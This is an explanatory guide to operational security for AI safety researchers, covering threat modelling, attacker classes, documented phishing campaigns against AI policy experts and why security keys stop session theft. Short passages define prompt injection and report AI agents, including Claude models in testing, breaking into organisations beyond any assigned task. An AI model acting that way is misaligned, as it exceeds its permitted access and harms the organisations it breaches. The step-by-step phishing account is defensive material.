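# Security practices for AI safety researchers and their communities

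## What operational security means for AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Operational security means finding out which information and access an adversary could use, and denying it to them without too much expense or disruption to the research. The adversary may be a foreign intelligence service, a thief, a rival company or a person with a grudge. Limiting the disruption is as important as denying access, because researchers who share nothing are hard to spy on but get very little research done.

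The field is small and loosely organised. Roughly 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2022, and that count leaves out many academics who do the same work but don't call it AI safety. Some of these people can get help from a corporate security department, but others have no security support.

### Who the researchers are and what they hold

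Staff at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI usually have the most information to protect. They may know about unreleased models, training methods, unfixed safety flaws and internal disagreements.

Outside evaluators, who test a company's models independently, can come close to that. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, names several such groups. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals, METR measures how much work a model can do by itself, and Irregular runs cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company gives testers like these early versions of models before release, versions with fewer safeguards, and in some cases the chain of thought, the running text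 in which a model reasons before it answers. For some biology tests, OpenAI let experts use a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, even a harmful one.

Academics and independent researchers can get some of the same access through programmes such as OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, which took applications from safety and security researchers. They also make discoveries of their own, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, which is dangerous until the company fixes it. Policy analysts may have draft legislation, a government's negotiating position, or the names of officials and employees who spoke to them in confidence.

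People who argue about AI risk on online forums may have no job in the field, but they still have information worth stealing, such as private messages, guest lists and a good idea of who trusts whom. An attacker who takes over a familiar account can also write to everyone else on the forum in its owner's name.

### A method from the Vietnam War

During the Vietnam War, American commanders assigned a small team with the cover name PURPLE DRAGON to find out how the enemy kept learning about air operations in advance. Ordinary security measures were already in place, according to *The National OPSEC Program* (1990), a monograph from the Interagency OPSEC Support Staff, the US government office that trained agencies in operational security. The team found that these measures were not enough, because the enemy could work out secrets from information that was not secret. *The relevance of OPSEC*,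 by Air Force major Robert Sweeney, gives aircraft call signs as an example. Anyone could pick them up by radio, and the crews' behaviour followed a pattern, so the enemy could combine the two to predict what would happen, where and when.

The team responded by studying American operations from the enemy's side. It named the method "operations security", or OPSEC, though civilians more often say "operational security". According to the DCMA, the Pentagon's contract management agency, President Reagan made it a government-wide requirement in 1988. A new presidential memorandum replaced his directive in January 2021. US intelligence officials now recommend the method to individuals and private organisations too, in ODNI's *Understanding OPSEC from an Organizational Perspective* (2023). OPSEC doesn't require a military frame of mind, and the Interagency OPSEC Support Staff's own first example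 is planning a surprise birthday party.

The glossary entry *operations security (OPSEC)*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists five steps: identify critical information, analyse threats, analyse vulnerabilities, assess risks and apply countermeasures. An evaluator at a five-person organisation might apply these steps when given three weeks with an unreleased model, including a version without safeguards.

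### The five steps, for one evaluator

**Identify critical information.** Critical information is the specific facts an adversary needs to act effectively. *Operations Security* (2012), the US military's joint doctrine on the subject, introduces this step with a warning from Frederick the Great: "If you try to hold everything, you hold nothing." So the evaluator's list should be short. It includes the login to the model, the transcripts in which the version without safeguards gives dangerous answers, the unpublished results, and the release date if the evaluator knows it. It doesn't include reading notes on public papers. The transcripts are also an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Most of the information on the list belongs to somebody else. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, the company's confidential information includes the outputs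 of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement.

**Analyse threats.** The evaluator asks who would want these things, why, and what they could do to get them. An intelligence service might want to know what the model can do. A criminal might want a login to a model that refuses nothing, while an investor might care only about the date. An easily forgotten part of this step in the military doctrine is working out what the adversary already knows, because it is too late to protect that. For example, OpenAI publicly names outside organisations that have tested its models and links to their reports, so an evaluator on that list would waste effort by hiding the relationship.

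**Analyse vulnerabilities.** The evaluator now looks at the work as an outsider would, searching for revealing details, which the doctrine calls "indicators". According to the 1990 monograph, the most accessible indicators are in support activities such as administration, budgeting and logistics. For the evaluator, these could include a calendar entry with the company's name in it, an unusual cloud-computing bill, or a joke on social media about not sleeping this week. An indicator counts as a vulnerability only if the adversary can collect the information, interpret it correctly and act on it in time. A calendar entry that leaks a month after the model's release doesn't make the release date vulnerable, because the date is already public.

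Some vulnerabilities are ways in rather than clues. Together, all the accounts, devices, software, people and habits through which an attacker could get in form the *attack surface*. The evaluator's includes at least these:

- *Spear phishing*, a deceptive message written for one person or a few, to steal a login or install malware. An invitation to review a paper would do.
- An *adversary-in-the-middle attack*, which often starts from such a message. The link opens a fake login page that relays the victim's password and one-time code to the real site and steals the resulting session, so the code gives no protection.
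- A *zero-day*, a software flaw for which the maker has no fix when attackers first use it.
- A *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its victims through software or a service they trust, such as a code library that the evaluator updates every week.
- *Prompt injection*, if the evaluator works with an *AI agent* (an AI model that acts on a computer, for example by running commands, reading files or sending messages). An attacker hides text in a page, file or message, and the agent follows the instructions in it.

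**To assess risks**, the manager weighs the damage from losing the information, and the likelihood that an adversary will obtain and use it, against the cost of protecting it. A measure is worth taking if it costs less than the amount by which it reduces the expected damage (the probability of loss multiplied by the damage). Nobody has good numbers for this formula, but rough ones are often enough to decide. The damage depends heavily on the *blast radius*, meaning everything an attacker can reach after compromising one account, device or program. If the evaluator's email account can reset the password to everything else, phishing takes the attacker little effort and is ruinous for the victim. A zero-day attack on a five-person organisation seems less likely, though AI systems that find software flaws may be changing that. The evaluator could rule out such an attack only by giving up the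 phone.

By this point the evaluator has a *threat model*, a description of what needs protecting, from whom, how an attacker might get it, and how much harm that would do.

**Apply countermeasures.** The evaluator buys a *security key*, a physical device that uses cryptography to prove the user's identity and works only with the genuine website, so it defeats the fake login page. A *passkey* does the same from a phone or computer. The evaluator also gives the calendar entry a nondescript name and keeps the transcripts in the company's test environment, off the laptop. The company revokes the evaluator's access on the day the tests end.

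Countermeasures can themselves reveal information. The doctrine's example is an army that suddenly camouflages a facility it had never hidden. An evaluator who posts every day but goes silent before each major release has the same problem, and would do better to post less all year. If no practical measure exists, the manager in the monograph must either accept the loss of effectiveness or cancel the operation. An evaluator could reasonably decline the unsafeguarded version of a model if there is nowhere safe to store its outputs. The process then repeats, because new information about an adversary requires a new analysis.

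Good security should also help evaluators find out more, because companies can trust them with more access. The arithmetic above leaves out this benefit. Hurel and colleagues describe a standoff in which developers restrict access because they worry about security, and evaluators then lack the information to do their job properly.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The example has mostly been about secrets leaking, but information security can fail in other ways too. NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004) groups these failures under the three standard headings.

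A loss of confidentiality is unauthorised disclosure. For example, a thief might read a policy analyst's notes and learn which official has been talking to the analyst. A loss of integrity is unauthorised modification, such as an intruder changing a handful of test scores so that a dangerous model appears to pass. This kind of damage is easy to overlook because nothing has leaked and no file is missing. A loss of availability is a disruption of access or use, as when criminals encrypt the only copy of a research group's data. It can also be accidental, as when a researcher loses the phone that generates their login codes.

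NIST has agencies rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, as low, moderate or high, by how much harm a loss of each would do. The ratings can differ a lot for the same material. A public table of safety test results needs no confidentiality, but its integrity matters greatly if people rely on it. Under the same standard, a system takes the highest rating of anything stored on it. A laptop with one file of whistleblowers' names therefore needs the protection that the names need, even if nothing else on it is sensitive. It is usually easier to move the file than to secure the laptop to that level.

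### Protecting people and protecting model weights

Much writing about AI security concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Guarding the weights is the job of the company that owns them, which has a professional security team, a known set of machines and authority over its employees.

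A community of researchers has no single employer in charge, and its information sits on personal phones, in group chats and in people's heads. The possible harms also differ from those to a data centre, because people can be frightened, for instance by *doxxing*, which means publishing someone's address or other private details to expose them to harm. Most of the defence consists of *information hygiene*, the routine choices people make about what to write down, share, keep, delete and publish.

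An attacker can compromise either researchers or AI systems without compromising the other. In a 2023 breach at OpenAI, the intruder obtained internal discussions among researchers and other employees but not the code behind the company's systems, according to the trade-press article *OpenAI Open to Federal Safety Testing*. But attackers can also reach systems through the people who use them. In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ often targeted employees' personal accounts to get past the second login check on their work accounts.

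### How the concern grew

Early security concerns focused on AI systems themselves. Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), both then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expected states and others to mount increasingly sophisticated attacks on leading AI projects. They argued that theft could put powerful AI in the hands of malicious or careless people, and could also speed up a race between developers, leaving too little time for safety work. Their post urged people to take up security careers. Open Philanthropy had been looking for a full-time security expert to help its grantees since February 2018 and had not found one. Good candidates could earn six or seven figures elsewhere, and the funder was wary of hiring someone it barely knew who would learn its grantees' security weaknesses. Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that demand for such specialists was then about 3 to 15 across work on global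 catastrophic risks, and thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years.

In May 2022 Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, argued that people who study AI policy could become targets merely because a government believes they have strategic information, even if it is wrong. They reasoned that governments can read the same arguments that persuaded the AI safety community that advanced AI matters, and that a government that believes those arguments will want to know what is going on.

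Readers objected that most AI research was public at the time, so it was unclear which secrets were worth keeping, and that small organisations had little hope against a determined state. Ladish and Heim largely granted the second point for ordinary companies making ordinary efforts. One reader pointed out that spying might even calm a race if it showed each side that the other was further behind than it feared. These are good reasons to be selective about what to protect, but they do little to weaken the narrower prediction about researchers, which later events bore out. In October 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026) reported a campaign against fewer than ten people.

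By April 2023, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours had added information security to its list of priority paths (*Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths*, 2023). Forum posts that year extended the concern from stolen information to manipulated beliefs, arguing that whoever controls a social media feed could use it to steer what the AI safety community thinks. This claim remains in dispute. One post introduced the term *clown attack* for discrediting an idea by having low-status people voice it.

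The community seems to have been less interested in everyday security habits than in security careers. Many AI safety people post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, and its *Information security* topic page shows readers' votes for each post. The 2019 careers post has 187 points and the post by Ladish and Heim has 134. A 2021 post on the privacy drawbacks of Facebook, Google and Slack has 58, and a July 2022 post with tips for moving to the encrypted messaging app Signal has 9. Votes are a crude measure, though, and practical tips may get fewer of them because they give readers little to argue about.

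## Working out who might target a researcher, and why

A threat model can fit on one page. The steps are to list the assets, name the adversaries who might want them, trace the routes each adversary could take, estimate how likely each loss is and how much harm it would do, and choose which risks to accept. Starting with the routes tends to produce a list of clever attacks that nobody would bother to use on the person in question.

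### What there is to take

Assets include access and contacts as well as documents, so even a blogger who has never seen a confidential file has some. The list of assets should record where copies of each one are kept and who would be harmed if it were lost or leaked. If a policy analyst's notes leak, the analyst is briefly embarrassed, but the official named in them may lose their job.

The hard part of protecting what a safety researcher knows is finding all the copies, because most of it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. The research organisation RAND concludes that "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, are much harder to contain than model weights for the same reason.

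### Who might want it

**State intelligence services** want to know what AI models can do, what other governments plan to do about them, and who advises whom. They can hack, recruit people, intercept communications and compel companies on their own territory to cooperate. AI safety people usually have China in mind, but Flo (*Now is a good time to update your threat model*, 2025) argued that they should also consider the US government. American companies host most of the community's messages, US spy agencies have had access to such data in the past, and AI has made it cheap to evaluate every message. Flo also thought an agency could easily list almost all effective altruists, but offered no evidence that one had done so. Flo conceded that encrypted tools may still not be worth the trouble for many groups.

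**Criminals** want money and mostly don't care about AI. A researcher is one address among millions to them, so their attacks are common and modest defences work well against them.

**Rivals** want what a researcher knows because it saves them time. Fortune (2026) describes a lawsuit in which Apple accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. Apple says an engineer who left for OpenAI after eight years failed to return at least one work laptop. These are allegations, but the route is plausible because a company can hire a researcher to get what they know.

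**Insiders** already have access. They may act for money, out of anger or conviction, or under pressure from someone else. In a small organisation, the insider could be a former volunteer whose login nobody removed.

**People with a grudge** want to frighten or punish their targets, and need little more than public records and free time. After the April 2026 attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, police found a document listing the purported names and addresses of AI executives and investors, Local News Matters reported.

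**AI agents** can work for any of these adversaries, adding speed and labour to attacks that someone else has a motive to carry out. In 2026, however, some agents also broke into organisations that nobody had asked them to attack.

### How capable the attackers are

Whether a motivated attacker succeeds depends largely on their resources. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, sorts attackers into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, each able to do everything the classes below it can. RAND wrote the classes for companies guarding model weights, so the table's last column is a judgement about how they apply to one person.

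| Class | Typical operation | Rough resources | An individual's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One hobbyist, several days, up to $1,000 | Can resist |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One skilled hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Can resist with good habits |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one person with inside access | Can resist many outsiders, and limit what an insider can reach |
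| OC4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state service | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Can raise the cost and hope to be a low priority |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Cannot resist, except by not having the secret |

The jump from OC3 to OC4 matters most. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts how feasible each was for each class. By RAND's scoring, eight are probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. They disagreed much more about what the top two classes can do, which is unsurprising because most operations by well-resourced states never become public.

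RAND assumed in its scoring that the victim is an average technology company with commonly available defences. A researcher with a reused password is an easier target, so the first two rows of the table apply only to people with basic protections in place.

Even the best state services have to choose their targets, though. In his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish said they can compromise almost anyone, but that doing so is expensive. Each time they use a zero-day, they risk exposing it, and once the software maker fixes the flaw, they have to spend millions of dollars on another. Ladish said a company ranked 400th on China's list of priorities faces a much milder threat than one near the top. The same reasoning applies to people. Most AI safety researchers are probably far down such a list, but a few with access to unreleased models or senior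 officials are not.

### Chinese hackers in North American research institutions

In June 2026 Google described a hacking group it calls UNC6508 and links to China. Between September 2023 and November 2025 the group broke into American and Canadian academic, medical and military research institutions. According to The Star's *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S.,Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026), the group wanted information on AI, military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, uncrewed vehicles, cyber warfare and medicine. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Target Medical, Military, and AI Research in North America* noted that the victims also included professional advocacy groups.

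The hackers exploited servers running REDCap, a program that medical researchers use for surveys and databases, and installed malware that stole staff logins, Cybersecurity Dive reported. They also tampered with administrators' email policy rules to forward sensitive messages to a Gmail account the hackers controlled, according to the *UNC6508* entry on Malpedia, a malware reference site.

The forwarding rules selected emails by topic, so researchers at a compromised institution could have their emails stolen for writing about a targeted subject, even if no intelligence officer had heard of them. A security key on the researcher's own account wouldn't have stopped this, because the institution's mail system forwarded the emails. The best defence for an academic who corresponds with evaluators or officials is to keep the most sensitive conversations out of university email.

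Google didn't name the victims, so outsiders can't tell whether any AI safety researchers were among them. CyberScoop reported that Google believes the known cases are only a fraction of the campaign, partly because the hackers stayed inside networks for more than a year before anyone noticed. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September that Google suspected the same group of running AI models inside cloud systems it had breached. A research group's cloud account is therefore worth stealing for its computing power, even if the files on it don't interest the hackers.

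### A startup inside Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral, which four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded a few months earlier, disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents worked under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for security flaws. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), they got in through third-party software for administration, sales, personnel and IT, and reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

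Anthropic confirmed the entry but described it as limited. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), the company said Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the business tools. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic said the agents never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

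The two companies also disagree about conduct. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of overstating the danger to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replies that it accessed as little data as possible. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so it benefits if the incident looks serious, while Anthropic benefits if it looks minor. The most useful outside opinion is from Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, who read Cathedral's draft report at the Washington Post's invitation. Stamos thought the researchers had found a major problem. Every company struggles with outside applications connected to its systems, Stamos said, but Anthropic could have managed them better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report.

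For a small organisation, the facts both companies agree on matter more than the dispute over severity. The agents got in through third-party business software of a kind that any nonprofit might use. By Cathedral's account, much of what they reached was a record of conversations. An evaluator who had discussed unpublished results with an Anthropic employee could have appeared in such a record without making any mistake.

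### A recording device at OpenAI

The third case needed no hacking. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. The engineer is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

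Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) details the complaint. Prosecutors allege that the engineer had no authority to enter the room, and that security staff later found a similar device in the engineer's bag. They also allege that the engineer had used a workplace software tool to ask about the capacities and calendars of meeting rooms, and about where executives met and where meetings with external partners took place. According to the complaint, people discussed research, product plans and dealings with governments in that room. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

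The first press release didn't allege that a government was involved. Prosecutors later alleged that the engineer had been in contact with the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for the engineer's wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

If the allegations are true, someone thought that conversation was worth a serious risk of prison. The alleged interest in external partners should especially concern outside evaluators and policy people, because they attend such meetings but can't inspect the room. They can ask the host how it checks its rooms, and they can leave out names and details the meeting doesn't require.

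### Tracing the routes

The next step is to ask which accounts, devices, people or companies an attacker could use to get each asset. In all three cases the attacker used something the victims shared with others, such as a survey server, a business tool or a conference room, so a researcher who thought only about their own laptop would have missed these routes.

Attackers can also combine leaks. In 2026 outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Tom's Hardware reported that they guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming formats for earlier models. They had learned those formats from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI. A naming format is the sort of unclassified detail that PURPLE DRAGON found the enemy collecting in Vietnam.

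Most people only need to trace access back two or three steps from each asset. Suppose an analyst's notes are in a cloud folder that opens with the analyst's email account, and anyone with access to the analyst's phone number can reset that account. The weakest of those links is the one to fix first.

### How AI changed the cost of an attack

Until recently, finding a zero-day in a major product usually took a skilled person weeks or months, which protected people who weren't worth that much effort. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026) reported that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The search that found it took about a thousand runs of the model and cost under $20,000. Anthropic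 engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning.

A sum of $20,000 is only twice the upper budget of an OC2 attacker. RAND's scores date from 2024, when RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially. A person could now plausibly spend $20,000 to get a capability that once belonged mainly to governments and well-funded companies. The comparison isn't exact, because finding a flaw is only one part of an operation. The attacker still has to get the exploit onto the right device and stay hidden afterwards. They also need a sufficiently capable model, though the episode with the outsiders suggests that restricting access doesn't keep everyone out.

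AI has also reduced the labour an attack requires. In November 2025 Anthropic said state-sponsored Chinese hackers had used its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 organisations. The AI carried out about 80 to 90 percent of the operation, and the humans occasionally stepped in with comments such as "Yes, continue", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators*.

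For researchers, attackers' use of AI agents to automate targeting may matter more than zero-days. The 400th person on an attacker's list used to be fairly safe because nobody had time to target them. If an agent can read a target's publications, write a convincing message and sort through the stolen mail, the attacker can go after many more people.

An agent may not need a clever exploit. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had hacked real organisations during security tests, after it inadvertently gave them access to the internet (Kelley, 2026, *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing*). Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs after a similar incident at OpenAI and found three such break-ins. The Deep View's *How Anthropic models made easy prey of 3 enterprises* reports that the models got in through weak passwords and exposed endpoints (services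 reachable from the open internet), and that the victims didn't notice. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argued that long-established basics still decide the outcome of such attacks. That seems right for these three organisations and is encouraging for anyone with limited time, though better passwords don't protect against a zero-day.

### Whether defenders will catch up

Anthropic's April report predicted that AI would help defenders more than attackers in the long run. It compared models like Mythos to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for making software safer. The maker of a program can search for flaws before release and fix each one for every user at once, which leaves fewer for attackers to find.

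The history of ordinary computing gives this argument some support. When Ladish asked the audience at the 2024 talk who had noticed malware or another compromise in the past year, very few people raised a hand. Ladish guessed that half the room would have done so in 2000, and credited the large technology companies with raising baseline security. But a show of hands misses attacks that nobody noticed, and Ladish added that the best attackers had kept up with these improvements.

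Small organisations may benefit late from security fixes, which protect only the people who install them. REDCap's maker issued several patches for critical flaws during 2023, the year the UNC6508 campaign began. Attackers have also become faster. According to The Deep View, the security firm CrowdStrike found that they went after 88 percent of known flaws within two days. A phone can update itself overnight, but a server that a volunteer set up in 2022 stays out of date until the volunteer remembers to update it. Software updates also won't remove an unnecessary connection between a scheduling app and the shared drive. Few five-person nonprofits have monitoring like Anthropic's, which flagged some of Cathedral's activity.

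Both arguments can be true, since they concern different machines. Someone who relies on a current phone and a large email provider gets most of the defenders' gains automatically. A group that runs its own servers and has connected twenty apps to its files gets much less, and will probably be worse off for some years unless it shuts most of them down.

### Ranking five risks for three people

The final steps require numbers, and those below are invented to illustrate the method, so they aren't suitable for a real assessment. Each cell is the probability of a loss in one year multiplied by the damage in lost working days. The damage includes harm to other people, converted as honestly as possible into that unit.

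| Risk | Policy analyst | Outside evaluator | Independent blogger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing takes over the main email account | 10% × 300 = **30** | 5% × 400 = **20** | 5% × 60 = **3** |
| A breach at a supplier exposes files | 5% × 200 = **10** | 8% × 500 = **40** | 5% × 10 = **0.5** |
| A colleague or friend leaks private material | 4% × 300 = **12** | 3% × 800 = **24** | 5% × 40 = **2** |
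| Someone publishes the person's home address | 2% × 100 = **2** | 1% × 100 = **1** | 8% × 150 = **12** |
| A device is lost, with the only copy of some work | 10% × 40 = **4** | 10% × 20 = **2** | 10% × 50 = **5** |

The analyst's greatest risk is phishing, because the email account contains the names of officials who spoke in confidence. The evaluator's greatest risk comes from suppliers, because many outside tools handle the evaluator's work. A leak of an unreleased model's dangerous answers could end the contract and harm strangers. The blogger has few secrets but many readers, some of them angry, so having their address published is a greater risk than losing a laptop. A single checklist for all three would lead at least two of them to focus on the wrong risk.

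Small differences in the table mean nothing, so the evaluator's 24 for a leak and 20 for phishing are effectively a tie. If the blogger has overestimated the chance of a published address threefold, the 12 falls to 4, just below the lost device. But the analyst could triple the 2 for a published address and still rank it well below phishing. Redoing the sums with each probability three times higher and three times lower shows which conclusions to trust.

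Multiplication also treats a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 days as equal to a certain loss of ten. Most people would rather lose the ten days. A loss that would end a career or put somebody in danger deserves attention even when its score is low.

### Choosing what to accept

The same table can help decide which defences are worth the time they take. Suppose a security key takes one day to buy and set up, and prevents nine in ten account takeovers. It saves the analyst 27 days a year, the evaluator 18 and the blogger 2.7, so all three should get one. Suppose that removing a home address from people-search websites takes two days a year and halves the chance that someone publishes it. This saves the blogger six days a year, but the analyst only one and the evaluator half a day, so the analyst and evaluator should probably accept the risk.

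A more time-consuming measure may be worthwhile for the evaluator but not the analyst. If moving sensitive files away from outside suppliers takes ten days a year and halves the expected loss, it saves the evaluator 20 days but the analyst only five. The analyst could still move the one file with the officials' names, which might take an hour.

An OC5 attack belongs on everyone's list of accepted risks, because no affordable defence will stop it. The analyst can still reduce what such an attack would find by never writing down the most sensitive name. Each accepted risk needs a short reason and a review date. The review should come sooner if something makes the person a more attractive target, such as access to a new model, a job in government or a post that a million people read.

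## Protecting accounts from phishing and impersonation

In the invented table above, the policy analyst's greatest risk was a hijacked email account. The best-documented attack on people in this field was an attempt to hijack such accounts. The security company Proofpoint, in *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), attributed it to a hacking group it calls TA419 and describes as China-aligned.

### How TA419 approached AI policy experts

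In February 2026, an AI policy analyst at an American think tank received an email with the subject line "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude". It appeared to come from a senior Anthropic employee and arrived during public debate about the US military's use of Claude.

From 8 July, TA419 sent emails posing as Lynne Parker, who used to be a senior official in the White House's science policy office. It later posed as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. According to Markovic (2026), *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*, some emails invited the recipient to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee". Others asked for a contribution to a Senate Foreign Relations Committee report on AI export controls and supply chains. Policy experts often get real invitations like these and can't ignore them all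 without giving up part of their job.

TA419 wrote to fewer than ten people at think tanks, universities and law firms, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). One recipient was Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy.

Proofpoint linked the group to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets. None of this is conclusive, since hackers can copy each other's tools and rent servers anywhere, and other governments also want to know where American AI policy is going. But the group's record is consistent with the link to China. Mascellino (2026) reports in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* that by April 2025 the group was already trying to steal logins from American and Japanese organisations, including law firms, universities, think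 tanks and defence companies. Stan notes that China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking, but these general denials don't address the details of this campaign.

Whoever was responsible, the choice of targets fits the interest in policy researchers that Ladish and Heim predicted in 2022. Proofpoint concluded that the group wanted to learn how the US makes AI policy and was less interested in stealing technology.

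Proofpoint's *Crossed wires*, a case study of Iranian espionage, describes another group of hackers who used the same approach on academics and foreign policy experts between June and August 2025. They began with harmless conversation and later sent links that imitated a file-sharing service.

### SweetSpecter's malware emails

In May 2024, another group tried to infect AI experts' computers. It used a free email account to send them a zip file with a message about an AI tool. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* reported fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation, which it didn't name.

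OpenAI later said that the group, known as SweetSpecter, had targeted its employees. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file named "some problems.zip". A victim who opened the file inside would have seen a document listing ChatGPT error messages while SugarGh0st RAT, a remote access trojan, installed itself in the background. The trojan could take screenshots, copy files and run commands.

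OpenAI's filters blocked SweetSpecter's emails before they reached any work inbox, but the group also emailed employees' personal addresses, which a company's filters don't cover. Proofpoint noted that almost all the addresses the group targeted in its campaigns appeared to be publicly available.

The evidence for a Chinese state operation is weaker here than for TA419. Proofpoint found signs that the operators used Chinese, but said it couldn't tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. OpenAI called the group a "suspected China-based adversary", relying on an outside source it considered credible.

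SweetSpecter had to get malware past a filter and onto the victim's computer, which has some chance of stopping it if it is up to date, whereas TA419 needed only a web browser on the victim's computer.

### From the invitation to the stolen session

TA419 used an adversary-in-the-middle attack, built partly from free software. Markovic's account and Woollacott (2026), in *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*, give the steps:

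1. The group sends an invitation with no malicious link, so an email filter has little to detect.
2. If the target replies, the group sends a shortened link that supposedly leads to more information.
3. The link opens a site with a fake OneDrive loading screen. Behind the screen runs a test that checks whether the visitor is human, which helps to keep out automated security scanners.
4. The browser moves to another site, which displays what looks like a OneDrive folder of relevant documents. When the target clicks one, a Chrome window seems to pop up with a Microsoft login form. The window is only a picture inside the page, and so is its address bar.
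5. The target types a password, and the site passes it to Microsoft's real servers. Microsoft asks for a one-time code as usual. The target types that too, and the site passes it on.
6. Microsoft accepts the login and sends back a session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps a browser logged in. The attackers' site keeps a copy.

With the cookie in their own browser, the attackers can read the target's email without the password or another code. TA419 had also added a script that let it watch each login live, submit the code as soon as it was valid and accept the "Keep me signed in" option, which makes the stolen session last longer.

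The most noticeable address bar in this attack is fake, so the standard advice to check the address bar may not expose it. Trying to drag the login window outside the web page is a better test, because a fake window can't move past the edges of the page that contains it. Password managers fill in a password only at the address where the user saved it, so an empty login form is also a warning.

These attacks no longer require a state's resources. In April 2025 the University of California, San Francisco, warned its staff about a phishing service that criminals could rent. UCSF's *PROOFPOINT IMPERSONATION* (2025) says the service stole Microsoft 365 passwords and cookies, and that its customers had sent emails that impersonated Proofpoint. Microsoft (2026) described a similar campaign that used fake disciplinary cases as bait. The emails carried a PDF with a link to "Review Case Materials".

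### Why a security key works where a code fails

A one-time code shows that somebody has the right phone, but not which website they typed the code into, so Microsoft's servers can't distinguish a code sent by the victim's browser from one relayed by an attacker. Phone approval prompts have the same weakness, because the victim approves the attacker's login, believing it is their own.

A security key signs the website's address as part of each login. When a user registers the key with a site, the key creates a pair of very large numbers, one private and one public, for that site alone. The private number never leaves the key, and the site stores the public one. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, the browser adds the actual address of the open page, and the key signs the result with the private number. The site then uses the public number to check the signature and confirms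 that the address is its own.

On TA419's page, the browser would have given the key that page's address. The key has no private number for that address, so it would have produced no signature for the attackers to relay. TA419 had registered web addresses that misspelled "heritage" to imitate the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank. A busy person can easily miss an extra letter, but the key protects them anyway because the browser compares every character.

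A passkey works the same way and is free. Its private number is stored on a phone or computer, and companies such as Apple and Google can copy it between a user's devices. This is convenient, but it makes the user's Apple or Google account more valuable to an attacker.

### How much protection each login method gives

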